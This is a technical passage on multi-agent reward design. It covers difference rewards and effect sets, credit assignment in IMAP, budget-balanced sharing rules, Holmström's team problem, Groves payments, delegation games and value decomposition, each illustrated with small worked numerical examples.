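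If the designer clamps both x and y to 0, the subtracted term is always G(0, 0) = 4. Agent 1's reward now rises by 1 when it chooses 1, exactly as G does.

### Effect sets

The repair works because the designer clamps everything that agent 1's choice can change. Wolpert and Tumer call this the agent's effect set. If z is the full record of what happened and z_{j,t} is the state of part j of the system at time t, the effect set of agent i contains every pair (j, t) for which z_{j,t} can change when agent i changes its action at time 0. It includes the agent's own later actions if they depend on its action at time 0.

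One agent may influence another only some of the time. For example, agent 2 might copy agent 1 only on days when a third agent is away. Wolpert and Tumer therefore define an effect set for each possible history and combine these sets, so y belongs to agent 1's effect set even on days when agent 2 does not copy agent 1.

For any set σ of such pairs, let CL_σ(z) be the record with every part in σ replaced by a fixed value. The difference reward is

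g_i = G(z) − G(CL_σ(z))

Wolpert and Tumer proved in 1999 that this reward has the right sign whenever the clamp is wide enough:

*A system is factored if each agent's reward is a difference reward whose clamped set σ contains that agent's whole effect set.*

The agent's action can't change anything outside σ, because σ contains the effect set, and everything inside σ has a fixed value. The clamped record and its G therefore don't depend on the agent's action, so the subtracted term is a context term.

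The theorem that describes all factored rewards also extends to this case. An agent's reward must still be a strictly increasing function of G, but the function can now depend on anything outside the effect set, including later events. For example, a designer could subtract the effect of tomorrow's rain on G from a delivery robot's reward, because the robot cannot change the weather.

The designer needs the record, the formula for G, and a list of what the agent can affect. She doesn't need to know how the system would have developed under a different action. The clamped record may even be one that could never occur. In the last column of the table, for example, the subtracted term is G(0, 1), although agent 2 would never choose 1 after agent 1 chose 0. The rewards in that column are −4 and −3, so agent 1 still prefers the better option.

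The designer could instead rerun the system with agent 1's action set to 0 and let agent 2 react. The result would again be a context term, but she would need a simulator or a model of agent 2's reactions. Clamping requires neither, but G must be defined for records that cannot occur. If she can only measure G by watching the real system, she cannot find G(0, 1) by clamping.

### What a wider clamp costs

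Clamping more of the record makes the reward safer, but it also removes less noise. Wolpert and Tumer measured this with a version of learnability based on small changes. It is the size of the reward's gradient with respect to the agent's own state, divided by the size of its gradient with respect to everyone else's. If σ contains the effect set, the gain over the team reward is

‖∇G(z)‖ / ‖∇G(z) − ∇G(CL_σ(z))‖

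where both gradients are with respect to the other agents' starting states. The agent's own gradient does not appear because it is the same for both rewards and cancels. The gain is large when the other agents affect G in nearly the same way before and after clamping, so that the two gradients in the denominator almost cancel.

Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a man in Peoria, Illinois, where the global reward G is the output of the American economy. A woman in Los Angeles also affects that output, but her effect depends on him almost not at all, so it cancels from his difference reward.

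The paper also applies the formula to the bar problem with 168 agents spread evenly over seven nights. It reports a gain of about 11, but its expression comes to about 23 for these numbers. The gain comes from removing the six nights the agent did not attend and most of the variation on the night it did.

The gain shrinks as the effect set grows, and disappears when the set includes every agent. Take the earlier system in which G is the sum of 100 agents' contributions, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the designer clamps agent 1 and m others, those m contributions stay in agent 1's reward, and the remaining agents' contributions cancel. Agent 1 then needs about 2m trials of each option to detect an increase of 1 in G. With nine others in the clamp, it needs about 18. With all 99, it needs about 200, as many as with the team reward, because clamping the whole system makes the subtracted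 term a constant, which removes no noise.

In a connected system, effect sets grow with time. In a ring of 100 agents where each one reacts to both neighbours every round, an action can reach two more agents per round, so after 50 rounds it can have affected everyone. The designer can still use a narrow clamp for actions near the end of a run, but a fully factored difference reward for an early action is close to the team reward.

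The designer can safely leave out parts of G that the agent affects only slightly if the omitted effects are small in total. Suppose one option adds 1 to agent 1's own contribution and takes 0.001 from each of the other 99. G still rises by about 0.9, and so does a reward based on agent 1's contribution alone, which rises by 1. But if the option takes 0.02 from each, only a fiftieth of the direct effect, G falls by 0.98 while the same reward still rises by 1.

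In the bar problem, an agent's choice changes other agents' rewards, which changes what they learn and therefore what they choose in later weeks. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* ignores these effects and includes only the agent's own present and later actions in its effect set. The agents still reached the best arrangement, so the omitted effects were probably too small to reverse many comparisons.

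### Guessed effect sets and subworlds

When reactions are strong, a poor guess about the effect set can badly hurt learning. Wolpert and Tumer built a test that works like the copying example but with more agents. Each leader had two followers, who had to attend the bar on whichever night their leader picked. G was a sum over these groups of three. In the first version, Wolpert and Tumer chose the values of G so that a leader who left both followers out of the clamp would learn the worst choice.

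The runs started with random guesses about who affected whom, and performance was poor and getting worse. At week 500, a program used past attendance to find the two agents most correlated with each agent and put them into that agent's clamp. G jumped almost at once to its best value. In a second version, with randomly generated values for G, the correction came at week 2,000. G dipped briefly and then rose to the optimum, whereas runs without the correction had stopped improving. Both results are averages over 50 runs.

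The influence was easy to find in this test because followers matched their leaders perfectly and the program was set to look for exactly two agents. In a messier system, two agents might make similar choices because both respond to the same outside condition, such as the weather. Including one in the other's clamp would add noise but do no other harm. Missing a real influence is worse, and this can happen when the program relies on correlations. If agents 1 and 2 each choose 0 or 1 at random, and agent 3 chooses 1 only when their choices differ, then agent 3's choice is uncorrelated with each of theirs, even though either of them can always change it.

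Wolpert and Tumer call a group of agents with nearly the same effect set a subworld. The designer clamps the whole group, and all its members get essentially the same reward, as if they were a small team with its own G. If 200 agents form 40 groups of five, and the agents react only to others in their group, each agent learns through the noise of four others instead of 199. In the example where G is a sum, this cuts the number of trials needed for each option from about 400 to about 8.

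In the packet-routing experiments, the agents handling traffic to the same destination effectively formed a subworld. Their rewards were only approximately factored, partly because they also affected traffic to other destinations, outside the subworld.

### Removing one agent's influence without a rerun

Clamping an effect set discards everything in it, including changes that other agents caused. If every agent slightly affects every part of the final state, each agent's reward becomes the team reward minus a constant. A designer who knows something about the dynamics can instead remove only one agent's influence.

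Wolpert and Lawson (2001), in *Designing Agent Collectives For Systems With Markovian Dynamics*, studied episodes in which the agents choose starting moves and the system then evolves by a fixed rule. The dynamics are Markovian, which means that each state depends only on the one before it. In the linear case, the final state is the sum of the agents' separate contributions, and each contribution is the agent's starting move a_i times a fixed column of numbers c_i. The final state without agent i is therefore

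z − a_i c_i

If agent 1's column is (1, 3) and its starting move is 2, it contributes (2, 6) to the final state. If the observed final state is (7, 10), subtracting that contribution leaves (5, 4). Had agent 1 chosen 1 instead, the final state would have been (6, 7), and subtracting its contribution of (1, 3) would also leave (5, 4). When G is the product of the two numbers, agent 1's reward is 70 − 20 = 50 for the first choice and 42 − 20 = 22 for the second, so its reward and G both differ by 28 between the two choices.

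The system has to run only once, which it does anyway. However, the designer must know each agent's column, information about the dynamics that an ordinary clamp does not require.

The calculation gets longer when the dynamics are not linear. If the update rule includes products of two agents' moves, Wolpert and Lawson treat each product as an extra component and remove every term that involves the agent whose reward is being calculated. With N agents, there are N such terms instead of one. For an arbitrary rule with two moves per agent, the number of components can grow to 2^N. They therefore also tried a Taylor approximation, which predicts the result of clamping an agent from the slope of the dynamics at the observed starting point. The approximation is accurate for small moves but ignores curvature, so the reward is only approximately factored.

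The simulations had 50 agents and randomly generated dynamics. Under the linear rule, agents did clearly better with these difference rewards than with the team reward, even when they could observe only part of the final state. The simulations also compared two versions of the difference reward for agents with partial observations, to test factoredness against noise. The first was the full G, broadcast to everyone, minus a clamped term computed from the parts the agent could see. This reward is factored, but the unseen parts appear only in the first term, so their noise does not cancel. The second used only the visible parts for both terms. This reduced the noise and removed the need for a broadcast, but the degree of factoredness fell to about 90%.

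Agents that could see 75% of the final state consistently did better with the misaligned reward. One experiment with the Taylor method made good directions harder to find. In it, agents with the team reward got worse over time, as did those with three of the four partial-observation rewards. The full difference reward and the fourth partial-observation reward, misaligned with 75% visibility, stayed robust. The misaligned reward with 25% visibility was among the three that failed, so misalignment did not help by itself.

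### Agreement at every step is not enough

An agent's actions can change the situation in which later steps occur. The problem can therefore remain even if each step is factored separately, with each agent receiving that step's G minus a term it cannot change during the step.

Suppose an agent can either run a machine on day 1, which produces 1, or repair it, which produces 0. On day 2 another agent runs the machine, which produces 5 if it was repaired and 2 if not. The total output G is therefore 5 if the first agent repairs the machine and 3 if it runs it. Suppose also that the first agent's reward each day is that day's output minus what the output would have been without the agent on that day. Its reward on day 2 is always 0, because it does nothing that day. Over both days it gets 0 for repairing and 1 for running, so it learns to run the machine, even though repairing gives a higher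 G.

Each daily reward is factored for that day's output, because the machine's condition at the start of day 2 is already part of that day's context. When the two days are taken together, that condition belongs to the effect set of the day 1 action, so a reward for that action has to clamp it.

Game theorists have met the same difficulty in Markov games, which are sequences of games where the current actions help determine the next state. *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) calls such a game a Markov potential game if one function tracks every agent's incentive to change its whole policy, measured by the agent's expected total reward. The paper shows that a Markov game can lack this property even if the game in every state is a potential game.

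A two-day version of matching pennies shows why. On day 1, each agent picks heads or tails, and nobody gets a reward. On day 2, agent 1 gets 1 if the day 1 picks matched, and agent 2 gets 1 if they differed. An agent's action never affects its reward on the same day, so each day is trivially a potential game, but the whole episode is matching pennies, which is not a potential game.

Conversely, Leonardos and colleagues found Markov potential games with states in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. They also proved that agents learning separately by policy gradient converge to a Nash equilibrium in Markov potential games, though the equilibrium may be a poor one. If every agent's total reward is the total G minus something its policy cannot influence, the expected total G is a potential for the game, so the convergence result applies.

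### Measuring the error in learned credit

Many systems score a team only once, at the end, for example as a win or a loss. A learning program can then fit a reward for each agent at each step, but the fitted rewards may leave out effects on other agents. In *Implicit Credit Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2026) worked out how large the resulting error can be for a method called IMAP.

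IMAP compares finished episodes and fits a model that gives higher scores to the ones with better outcomes. For each agent i, the model has a function q_i that scores the agent's action given what it observes, and a function v_i that scores the observation alone. The agent's reward at step t is

r_{i,t} = q_i(o_{i,t}, a_{i,t}) − γ v_i(o_{i,t+1})

Here o is the agent's observation, and the discount γ gives later steps slightly less weight. The learned team reward is Σ α_i r_{i,t}, where the weights α_i are nonnegative and sum to 1. Each agent learns from its own r_i, scaled by α_i.

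In a one-step task, this is an ordinary difference reward. There is no next observation, so the team reward is Σ α_j q_j, and α_i q_i is that sum minus the other agents' terms. Agent i cannot affect those terms if the agents act independently given the state, so the average update is correct for the learned team reward.

Over several steps, agent i can steer the others into states where their rewards are higher or lower. Whether this matters depends on how well each v_j matches its q_j. Bui and colleagues define the mismatch as

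e_j(s) = the average of q_j in state s under agent j's current policy, minus v_j

When agent j's rewards are added up over an episode, the v_j subtracted at each step is added back at the next, so the total is the starting v_j plus the discounted sum of the gaps q_j − v_j. Let e_j(s) be the average gap in state s. Other agents can change agent j's expected total by steering it to different states if and only if e_j varies between states, so ignoring their influence does no harm when e_j is the same in every state.

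For full returns, meaning that each action gets credit from all the rewards that follow it in the episode, the exact error in the gradient is

−E[ Σ_t Σ_i γ^(t+1) ∇log π_i(a_{i,t}) · ( E[M_{i,t+1} | s_t, a_{i,t}] − E[M_{i,t+1} | s_t] ) ]

M_{i,t+1} is the discounted sum of the other agents' weighted mismatches from the next step on. The large bracket is how much agent i's action changes that sum. The error is therefore zero if the action cannot change which states the others reach, or if their mismatches are the same in every state they could reach.

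Let ε be the largest range of any e_j across states, and H the number of steps. The size of the error is then at most

(ε/2)(γ + γ² + … + γ^(H−1))

Size here means the largest error in the predicted gain from a small policy change that alters the distribution of episodes by one standard unit. The bound grows with the length of the episode but not with the number of agents. Steps at which the mismatches are exactly constant add nothing to it. With 100 steps and a γ of 0.99, the bound is about 31ε, so it guarantees little unless the mismatches are nearly constant.

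Bui and colleagues found a case that reaches the bound. Agent 1 makes one choice at the start. Agent 2's mismatches are then +ε/2 for the rest of the episode on one branch and −ε/2 on the other. If all the weight is on agent 2, the learned team return depends entirely on agent 1's choice, yet agent 1's update is zero. In the copying example too, one agent makes the choice and most of the consequences appear in another agent's part of the record.

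The bound requires complete episodes, a reward model that stays fixed during the update, and a q_i that uses only agent i's own action. It also describes the average update before the training program limits or rescales it. Bui and colleagues trained with a standard mixture of observed rewards and a critic's predictions instead of full returns. A setting λ controls the mixture. λ = 1 gives full returns, and their experiments used 0.95. The mixture adds a second source of error, the gap between the shared critic's value and each agent's v_i. They also derived an exact formula for this case, but the simple bound does not cover it.

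They tested both sources of error in a relay task with two agents and four decisions. They froze trained models and changed the agents' functions in ways that cancelled in the team reward. Changing only the q functions alters the mismatches, while changing the q and v functions together alters the gap to the critic but not the mismatches. At λ = 0.95, the theory predicts that the first change should move the agents' updates λ/(1 − λ) = 19 times as far as the second. The average movements over ten models were 0.11496 and 0.00605, a ratio of 19.0. The first effect vanished at λ = 0 and the second at λ = 1, also as predicted.

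This is good evidence that the formulas and the code are right. It also shows that agents can get different updates while the team reward stays the same. Since the policies were frozen, it does not show how much these errors hurt learning.

The benchmark results suggest that separate credit helps, but often only a little. In all nine simulated StarCraft battles, replacing a shared learning signal with IMAP's separate ones raised the average win rate, by 0.48 to 3.66 percentage points. In one ten-against-ten battle, the new reward model raised the win rate from 21% to 32%, and separate credit then raised it to 34%. Each method had five training runs, and several of the gains from separate credit are smaller than the variation between runs. The gains were larger on some robot-control tasks, such as Hopper, where the score rose from 296 to 361.

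All the theory concerns the *learned* team objective, which may differ from the real G. IMAP learns only which of two episodes was better, not by how much. Suppose real outcomes of 0, 1 and 10 get learned scores of 0, 1 and 2. The model ranks every pair of episodes correctly. A policy that always produces an outcome of 1 has an average learned score of 1, while a policy that produces 10 in 40% of episodes and 0 otherwise has an average of 0.8. The second policy is four times as good by the real outcomes, but a perfectly accurate gradient for the learned objective would favour the first.

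### When nobody can contribute alone

Some tasks produce nothing until several agents act together. If a rock needs three rovers to examine it, a rover that arrives first adds nothing to G, and its difference reward is 0. No other factored reward can encourage that first arrival either, because under the sign condition a move that leaves G unchanged can't raise the agent's reward.

The agents can still learn if they sometimes arrive together by chance, but the signal is weak. When each rover visits the rock with probability 0.1, a rover's choice matters only if both of the others are there, which happens in one round in a hundred.

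Bui and colleagues measured this kind of signal by adding up the variances in the expected outcome due to each agent's own choice. For one group of k agents that must all act, each with probability ρ, the total is kρ^(2k−1)(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.1, the total is 0.09 for an agent that can succeed alone and 0.000027 for a group of three, about 3,300 times smaller. They also proved a lower limit for tasks built from "and" and "or" conditions in which each agent's decision counts once. The limit depends on the chance of success, the size of the groups and how often agents try to act, but not separately on the size of the whole team.

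*D++* (Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues, 2016) proposed adding agents to the record instead of removing them. The method places imaginary copies beside an agent until G rises, then gives the agent the increase divided by the number of copies. It uses the ordinary difference reward instead if that is larger. A rover alone at a rock worth 10 needs two imaginary partners, so it gets 10/2 = 5 for being there.

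This gives the first rover a reason to come, but the system is no longer factored. Suppose there is also a rock worth 4 that one rover can examine alone, and the other two rovers are idle. Agent 1 gets 4 for going to the small rock and 5 for going to the large one, although G is 4 if it goes to the small rock and 0 if it goes to the large one. If the other two also follow their rewards, all three meet at the large rock and G is 10. No sequence of individually useful moves would have achieved this. If one of the other two has broken down, the remaining two rovers wait at the large rock, each with a reward of 10, while G stays at 0.

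## When rewards must add up or agents have costs and aims of their own

A designer has less freedom to choose rewards when the rewards are money that someone must provide, or when the agents are people or other people's programs.

Rewards can add up to G and still be factored, for example when each of n agents gets G/n. Fixed shares of 70% and 30% would also work for two agents. In the two-site example, equal shares give each agent 7.5 when they are at different sites. The agent at B then gets 2.5 more than its site produces, and the extra comes from site A.

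Difference rewards usually don't add up to the global reward. With the "absent" clamp, two agents at A get 2 each, for a total of 4, while the site produces 12. When agents help each other, the rewards add up to more than the global reward. If a site produces 1 with one agent and 4 with two, each of the two agents gets 3, for a total of 6.

No other choice of subtracted terms makes the rewards sum to G in the two-site example. Suppose agent 1 gets G − D₁ and agent 2 gets G − D₂, where each D depends only on the other agent's site. The rewards sum to G only if D₁ + D₂ = G at every joint action. The total of D₁ + D₂ over AA and BB uses the same four numbers as the total over AB and BA, so G would need equal totals over the two pairs. But its totals are 12 + 6 = 18 and 15 + 15 = 30.

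G/n avoids the problem because the sign condition doesn't depend on the size of a reward. An agent that gets half of every gain still prefers the same options, as long as it has nothing else to weigh against the reward.

### Dividing each site's output among the agents there

Suppose that each site must pay out exactly what it produces, and only to the agents there. Researchers call such a rule budget-balanced. Gopalakrishnan (2013), in *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*, illustrates this kind of sharing with graduate students who choose research projects. Each project earns a reward that depends on who works on it, and a rule divides the rewards among the students. If the rule is local, students on one project have no claim on another's reward. In the two-site example, this rules out G/2 and every other factored reward:

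*No way of dividing each site's output among the agents there is factored.*

An agent alone at B gets the whole 5. At AA, either agent would raise G from 12 to 15 by moving to B, so the sign condition requires each to get less than 5 at A. Their rewards would then total less than 10, but the rewards at site A must add up to 12. The proof also covers unequal divisions, including ones that depend on which agent is which.

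A system can fail the sign condition and still reach the best outcome. For example, if agent 1 takes two thirds of the output whenever the two agents share a site, it prefers A wherever agent 2 is. Agent 2 would get 4 by sharing A but gets 5 alone at B, so it goes to B and G is 15. The system is still not factored, because agent 1 would lose reward by leaving AA.

Problems arise when one rule for dividing rewards has to work in many situations. However the rule divides site A's 12, at least one agent gets 6 or more. In a game where that agent can choose either site and the other can only go to A, the best joint action sends the first agent to B. It would get only 5 there, so it goes to A instead, which means the best joint action is not an equilibrium.

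This is a small case of a general result. Marden and Wierman (2009), in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*, proved that budget-balanced rewards cannot guarantee that the best joint action is a Nash equilibrium. Marden and Wierman (2013), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, state more fully the assumptions that the rewards are local, scalable and budget-balanced. Scalable means, roughly, that the designer fixes the rule for a site without knowing what other sites exist or which agents can reach them. Neither G/n nor the two-thirds rule is a counterexample, because G/n is not local and the two-thirds rule works in one game but fails in another.

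The 2013 paper also addresses when a local, budget-balanced rule guarantees that an equilibrium exists. With an equal split, there may be no equilibrium if output depends on which agents are at a site. Take two identical sites, each of which produces 2 with only agent 1, 10 with only agent 2, and 12 with both. Agent 1 gets 6 if it shares a site and 2 if it is alone, so it follows agent 2. Agent 2 gets 6 if it shares and 10 if it is alone, so it moves away. One of them can always gain by moving, so no choice of sites is an equilibrium, although G is 12 wherever they go.

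Giving agent 1 a reward of 2 and agent 2 a reward of 10 would end the chase. These are their Shapley values, which are their average contributions over all the orders in which they could have arrived. Marden and Wierman proved that, under the same three assumptions, guaranteeing an equilibrium requires computing a Shapley value. This generally takes a lot of computation. With 20 agents at a site, one agent's Shapley value depends on what it adds to each of 524,288 possible groups of the others, whereas a difference reward needs only two evaluations of the site's output.

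Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that giving up budget balance, or using a rule made for the particular sites at hand, adds fewer options than it seems to. They fix the sites' output functions and ask which local rules guarantee an equilibrium for every set of sites with those functions and every set of options for the agents. A rule does so exactly when it gives agents their Shapley values, possibly weighted, for some output functions, which need not be the real ones unless the rule must also balance the budget.

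The same paper proves an equivalent version in terms of what each agent adds to its site, which is the difference reward with an "absent" clamp. Under the equal split, an agent gets 10 alone at A and 6 if it shares. Those are also the difference rewards for an imaginary site that produces 10 with one agent and 16 with two. For site B, the imaginary site produces 5 with one agent and 8 with two. The total output of these imaginary sites is the equal split's potential function plus 8, so the equal split is factored for a global reward that is highest at AA. Every local rule that guarantees an equilibrium works like this, except that a rule may give agents different weights or rank some ahead of others.

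A budget-balanced rule can lead to a higher G than a factored one. Suppose a joint site produces 1 with one agent and 4 with two, and each agent also has a private site that produces 2.5. G is 5 if both use their private sites and 4 if both use the joint site. At the joint site, difference rewards give each agent 3, so neither leaves and G can stay at 4. The equal split gives them 2 each, so they leave and G rises to 5. But if agent 2's private site produces only 0.5, G is highest when both use the joint site. Difference rewards keep both agents there, while the equal split leads agent 1 to leave and G ends up at 3.5.

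*Optimal Utility Design in Convex Distributed Welfare Games* (2018) shows that this conflict is general when each site's output rises at an increasing rate. A rule with the best possible guarantee for its worst equilibrium can have only a limited guarantee for its best one, and vice versa. Among rules with the best worst-case guarantee, only the Shapley value has the best guarantee for its best equilibrium.

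Marden and Wierman avoid their own impossibility result by letting rewards depend on a state, which is information beyond the current joint action. A simple state is the order in which agents arrived. Each agent gets what it added to its site's output when it arrived, so the first agent at A gets 10 and the next gets 2. The rewards at a site always sum to its output and can be computed from that site's records alone. When both agents are at A, the later arrival gets 2 but would get 5 at B, so it moves. When there is one agent at each site, the agent at B would get only 2 by moving to A, so it stays.

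Arrival order still does not make the system factored. If only the agent that arrived first at A can leave, it stays to keep its reward of 10, and G remains at 12. The best joint action is now an equilibrium, but so is a worse one. In *Designing Games for Distributed Optimization*, Li and Marden (2013) go further by using states differently, to design local rewards for which the game's equilibria correspond exactly to the best solutions of the global problem.

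### Effort that nobody else can see

G/n also fails when an agent bears a cost that the others cannot see. Suppose each of two agents can choose to work, which produces 6 and costs that agent 4 in effort. G is total output minus the total cost of effort, so each agent's work adds 2 to G. The agents split the output equally.

| Who works | Output | G | Agent 1's share minus its effort | Agent 2's share minus its effort |
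|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Only agent 1 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Only agent 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that works gets half of the 6 it produces, and this 3 is less than its cost of 4. Each agent is better off by 1 if it stops, whatever the other does, so both stop and G is 0.

No other way of dividing the output would help. For both agents to keep working, each one's pay must be at least 4 higher when output is 12 than when it is 6. Total pay would then have to rise by at least 8, but output rises by only 6.

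The economist Bengt Holmström proved the general result in 1982. Let y be the output, which depends on everyone's effort, e_i the effort of agent i, and c_i(e_i) its cost. Agent i's pay s_i(y) can depend only on the output. The best level of effort is where a little more adds as much to output as it costs:

∂y/∂e_i = c_i′(e_i)

But the agent chooses the level at which a little more effort adds as much to its own pay as it costs:

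s_i′(y) · ∂y/∂e_i = c_i′(e_i)

For these to agree, s_i′(y) must be 1, so every agent must receive all of any small increase in output. With n agents, the slopes s_i′(y) would then have to sum to n, but they sum to 1 if the payments always sum to y. Holmström also covered payments that jump at some level of output. His result is stronger than a failure of the sign condition because it rules out any equilibrium at the best levels of effort.

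The obstacle is that the team can divide its output but not its effort. If everyone could see who had worked, the team could pay each worker 4 to cover the effort and then split the rest equally. When only agent 1 works, it would get 4 + 1 = 5 and agent 2 would get 1. Each agent would end up with G/2 after its costs, so both would work.

In a team of n with equal shares, effort is worthwhile to an agent only if it produces more than n times its cost. In a firm of 100 people, an hour that costs an employee 4 must produce more than 400. Holmström's problem is separate from the noise that Wolpert and Tumer blamed for the weakness of stock options in large companies, and it remains even for an employee who sees her own effect on the share price perfectly.

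His solution was to bring in an outsider who absorbs the difference between the output and the total payments. In the example, each agent could get the whole output minus 6. If both work, they get 6 each and the payments add up to 12. If one stops, output is 6, both agents get nothing, and the outsider keeps the 6. If both stop, each owes the outsider 6. Working now raises an agent's pay by 6 and costs it 4, so it gains 2, as G does. The system is factored because each payment is the full output minus a constant.

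An alternative scheme pays each agent 6 if output reaches 12 and nothing otherwise, so no agent ever owes money. But if one agent stops working, the other would spend 4 on effort and receive nothing, even though its work would still add 2 to G. Both agents stopping is therefore a second equilibrium.

Both schemes give the outsider a reason to want the team to fail. Under either, the outsider gains 6 if one agent stops working, and that agent loses only 2. If the outsider secretly paid that agent 3 to stop, both would be better off, while the other agent would work for nothing.

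### Preferences that only the agents know

The designer may not know what G is. If G is the total value of an outcome to a group of people, she has to ask them how much they value it, and they may lie.

Theodore Groves found a payment rule in the early 1970s that makes honesty safe. Each person j reports a value r_j(x) for every possible outcome x, and an organiser picks the outcome with the highest total. Person i then receives the others' reported values for that outcome, plus a term h_i that does not depend on i's own report. If v_i(x) is what the outcome is really worth to person i, she ends up with

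v_i(x) + Σ_{j≠i} r_j(x) + h_i

The first two parts add up to the total value of the outcome, using i's true value and the others' reported values. The last part is a context term, so this is a difference reward with −h_i as the subtracted term. Person i's report affects her result only by changing the organiser's choice. If she is honest, the organiser maximises the same total she wants to maximise, so no lie can do better, whatever the others report.

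Economists and builders of learning agents use the free term h_i for different purposes. A person who understands the rules doesn't need a low-noise reward, so economists choose h_i to control who pays how much. Wolpert and Tumer chose it to make learning easier. They describe the "absent" clamp as close to what economists call endogenizing externalities, which means making each agent bear its effects on others.

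Suppose three bidders in an auction value the single item at 10, 8 and 6, and h_i is minus the highest total value the others could have had without bidder i. The highest bidder wins. Without that bidder, the item would have gone to the bidder who values it at 8, so the winner pays 8 and gains 2. The losers pay nothing.

Somebody has to receive the 8. In slides about airports' auctions for airlines, Faltings (2006) points out that the airlines have a reason to be honest, but an airport that keeps the proceeds can earn more by providing bad service. He concludes that the airport should earn its fees but nothing from the auction.

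The organiser can return part of the money to the bidders, as long as nobody's refund depends on their own bid. One proposal Faltings lists is Cavallo's 2006 redistribution rule. For a single item and three bidders, it gives each bidder a third of the second-highest bid among the other two. If the bids are 10, 8 and 6, the two highest bidders get 2 each and the lowest gets about 2.67, which leaves about 1.33 of the 8 collected.

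In other cases the organiser runs a loss. Suppose a bridge costs 10 and the two people who would share it value it at 7 and 6. Their total value is 13, so the bridge is worth building. Neither would have got it without the other, so each pays the part of the cost that the other's value does not cover. The first pays 10 − 6 = 4 and the second pays 10 − 7 = 3, which leaves the organiser to cover the remaining 3.

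No choice of h_i balances the budget in every case. The same argument ruled out balanced difference rewards for the two sites. With two people, a balanced budget would require the highest possible net value to be the sum of a term that depends only on the first person's value and a term that depends only on the second's. If the first person's value can be 3 or 7 and the second's can be 2 or 6, the bridge is worth building only when the values are 7 and 6. The net value is then 3, and it is 0 for the other three combinations. If the net value were such a sum, its total over (7, 6) and (3, 2) would equal its total over (7, 2) and (3, 6), but the totals are 3 and 0.

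Faltings describes a more general result from game theory, that no system can guarantee efficiency, honest reporting, voluntary participation and a balanced budget all at once. Which one to give up depends on the case. A city might give up a balanced budget and subsidise the bridge, whereas roommates with no outside subsidy may have to forgo some worthwhile purchases.

Groves payments also protect only against one person lying alone. If both people claim that the bridge is worth 100 to them, neither pays anything, because each claim covers the whole cost for the other. They gain 7 and 6 instead of 3 each, and the organiser pays the full 10. They could do the same with a bridge worth only 1 to each of them.

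### Agents that serve different owners

The designer's position is weakest when several people each build an agent for themselves. Suppose two companies each own one agent in the two-site example, and each company's income is the equal split. Each company rewards its agent with the company's income, so each agent's aim matches its owner's exactly. Both agents go to A, and each company gets 6.

A company could instead use G as its agent's reward, but it would earn less. An agent rewarded by its company's income always goes to A, and if the other agent is rewarded by G, it goes to B. If both agents are rewarded by G, they end up at different sites, and the table assumes that each is equally likely to be the one at A.

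| Company 1's agent maximises | Company 2's agent maximises | Company 1's income | Company 2's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own income | Own income | 6 | 6 |
| G | Own income | 5 | 10 |
| Own income | G | 10 | 5 |
| G | G | 7.5 on average | 7.5 on average |

The choice of rewards is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each company does better with a selfish agent whatever the other does, but both would do better if both installed G.

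Delegation games are games in which people, called principals, act through agents. Alignment fails when an agent's preferences differ from its principal's, and cooperation fails when the agents miss gains they could have made together. The two selfish agents at A are perfectly aligned with their owners but cooperate badly. If they could make binding agreements, one could pay the other to move to B, and both companies would earn more than 6.

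Good cooperation does not help if alignment is poor. Suppose both agents have come to prefer being together at B to anything else. They will easily agree on BB, and each company will earn 3. Better cooperation would only make them more reliable at producing this outcome, which neither owner wants.

A short calculation shows how the two failures combine. Suppose each agent i's valuation of any outcome is within δ_i of its principal's. The agents' total for the principals' best outcome is then at most Σδ_i below the principals' own total. For the outcome the agents actually choose, it is at most Σδ_i above the principals' total. It follows that

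principals' loss ≤ agents' loss + 2Σδ_i

where each loss is the gap between the highest possible total and the total for the chosen outcome. The agents' loss measures their failure to cooperate, and the δ_i measure misalignment. Both have to be small for the bound to promise a good result.

However, the bound compares numbers, and preferences have no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's valuations by 10 doesn't change the choices it makes on its own, but its wishes then count ten times as much when the agents maximise their total. Suppose one principal values outcome X at 6 and outcome Y at 1, and the other values X at 4 and Y at 5. X has the higher total, 10 against 6. If the second agent's valuations are multiplied by 10, the totals become 6 + 40 = 46 for X and 1 + 50 = 51 for Y, so the agents choose Y.

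Each agent ranks the outcomes as its principal does, and the two agents cooperate perfectly by their own measure. The problem is calibration, the relative weight that each principal gets. The second principal could not discover the factor of ten by watching her agent act alone. She also has little reason to look for it, because it gets her 5 instead of 4.

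## Rewards and value functions learned from data

A designer can calculate a difference reward if she has a formula for G, or a simulator that can run without one of the agents. Often she has only records of what the agents did and how well the team performed. A program must then estimate each agent's signal from the shared outcome. As with COSAC, signals that are factored for the program's model of G may not be factored for the real G.

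### Splitting a team's value among the agents

From 2017, many researchers approached this problem through value decomposition. This method learns a function, Q_tot, that estimates the total reward the team can expect, and builds it from a separate value function Q_i for each agent. Each Q_i takes only that agent's own observation and action, so after training an agent can act alone by choosing the action with the highest Q_i. In VDN (Sunehag et al., 2017), Q_tot is the sum of the agents' values. In QMIX (Rashid et al., 2018), a learned function combines the values, and its output never falls when one of them rises.

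The agents' separate choices have to fit together. The individual-global-max condition requires that each agent's best action, taken together, is the best joint action:

argmax_a Q_tot(x, a) = (argmax Q_1(o_1, a_1), …, argmax Q_n(o_n, a_n))

Here x is the state and o_i is what agent i observes. If several joint actions tie for best, the agents only need to choose one of them. VDN and QMIX satisfy the condition by design, because Q_tot is highest when every Q_i is highest.

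This condition constrains only the top choice, not every comparison as the sign condition does. Suppose that in the two-site example a program gives agent 1 values of 9 for A and 0 for B, and gives agent 2 values of 3 for A and 6 for B.

| Agent 1's site | Agent 2's site | G | Q_1 + Q_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 12 | 12 |
| A | B | 15 | 15 |
| B | A | 15 | 3 |
| B | B | 6 | 6 |

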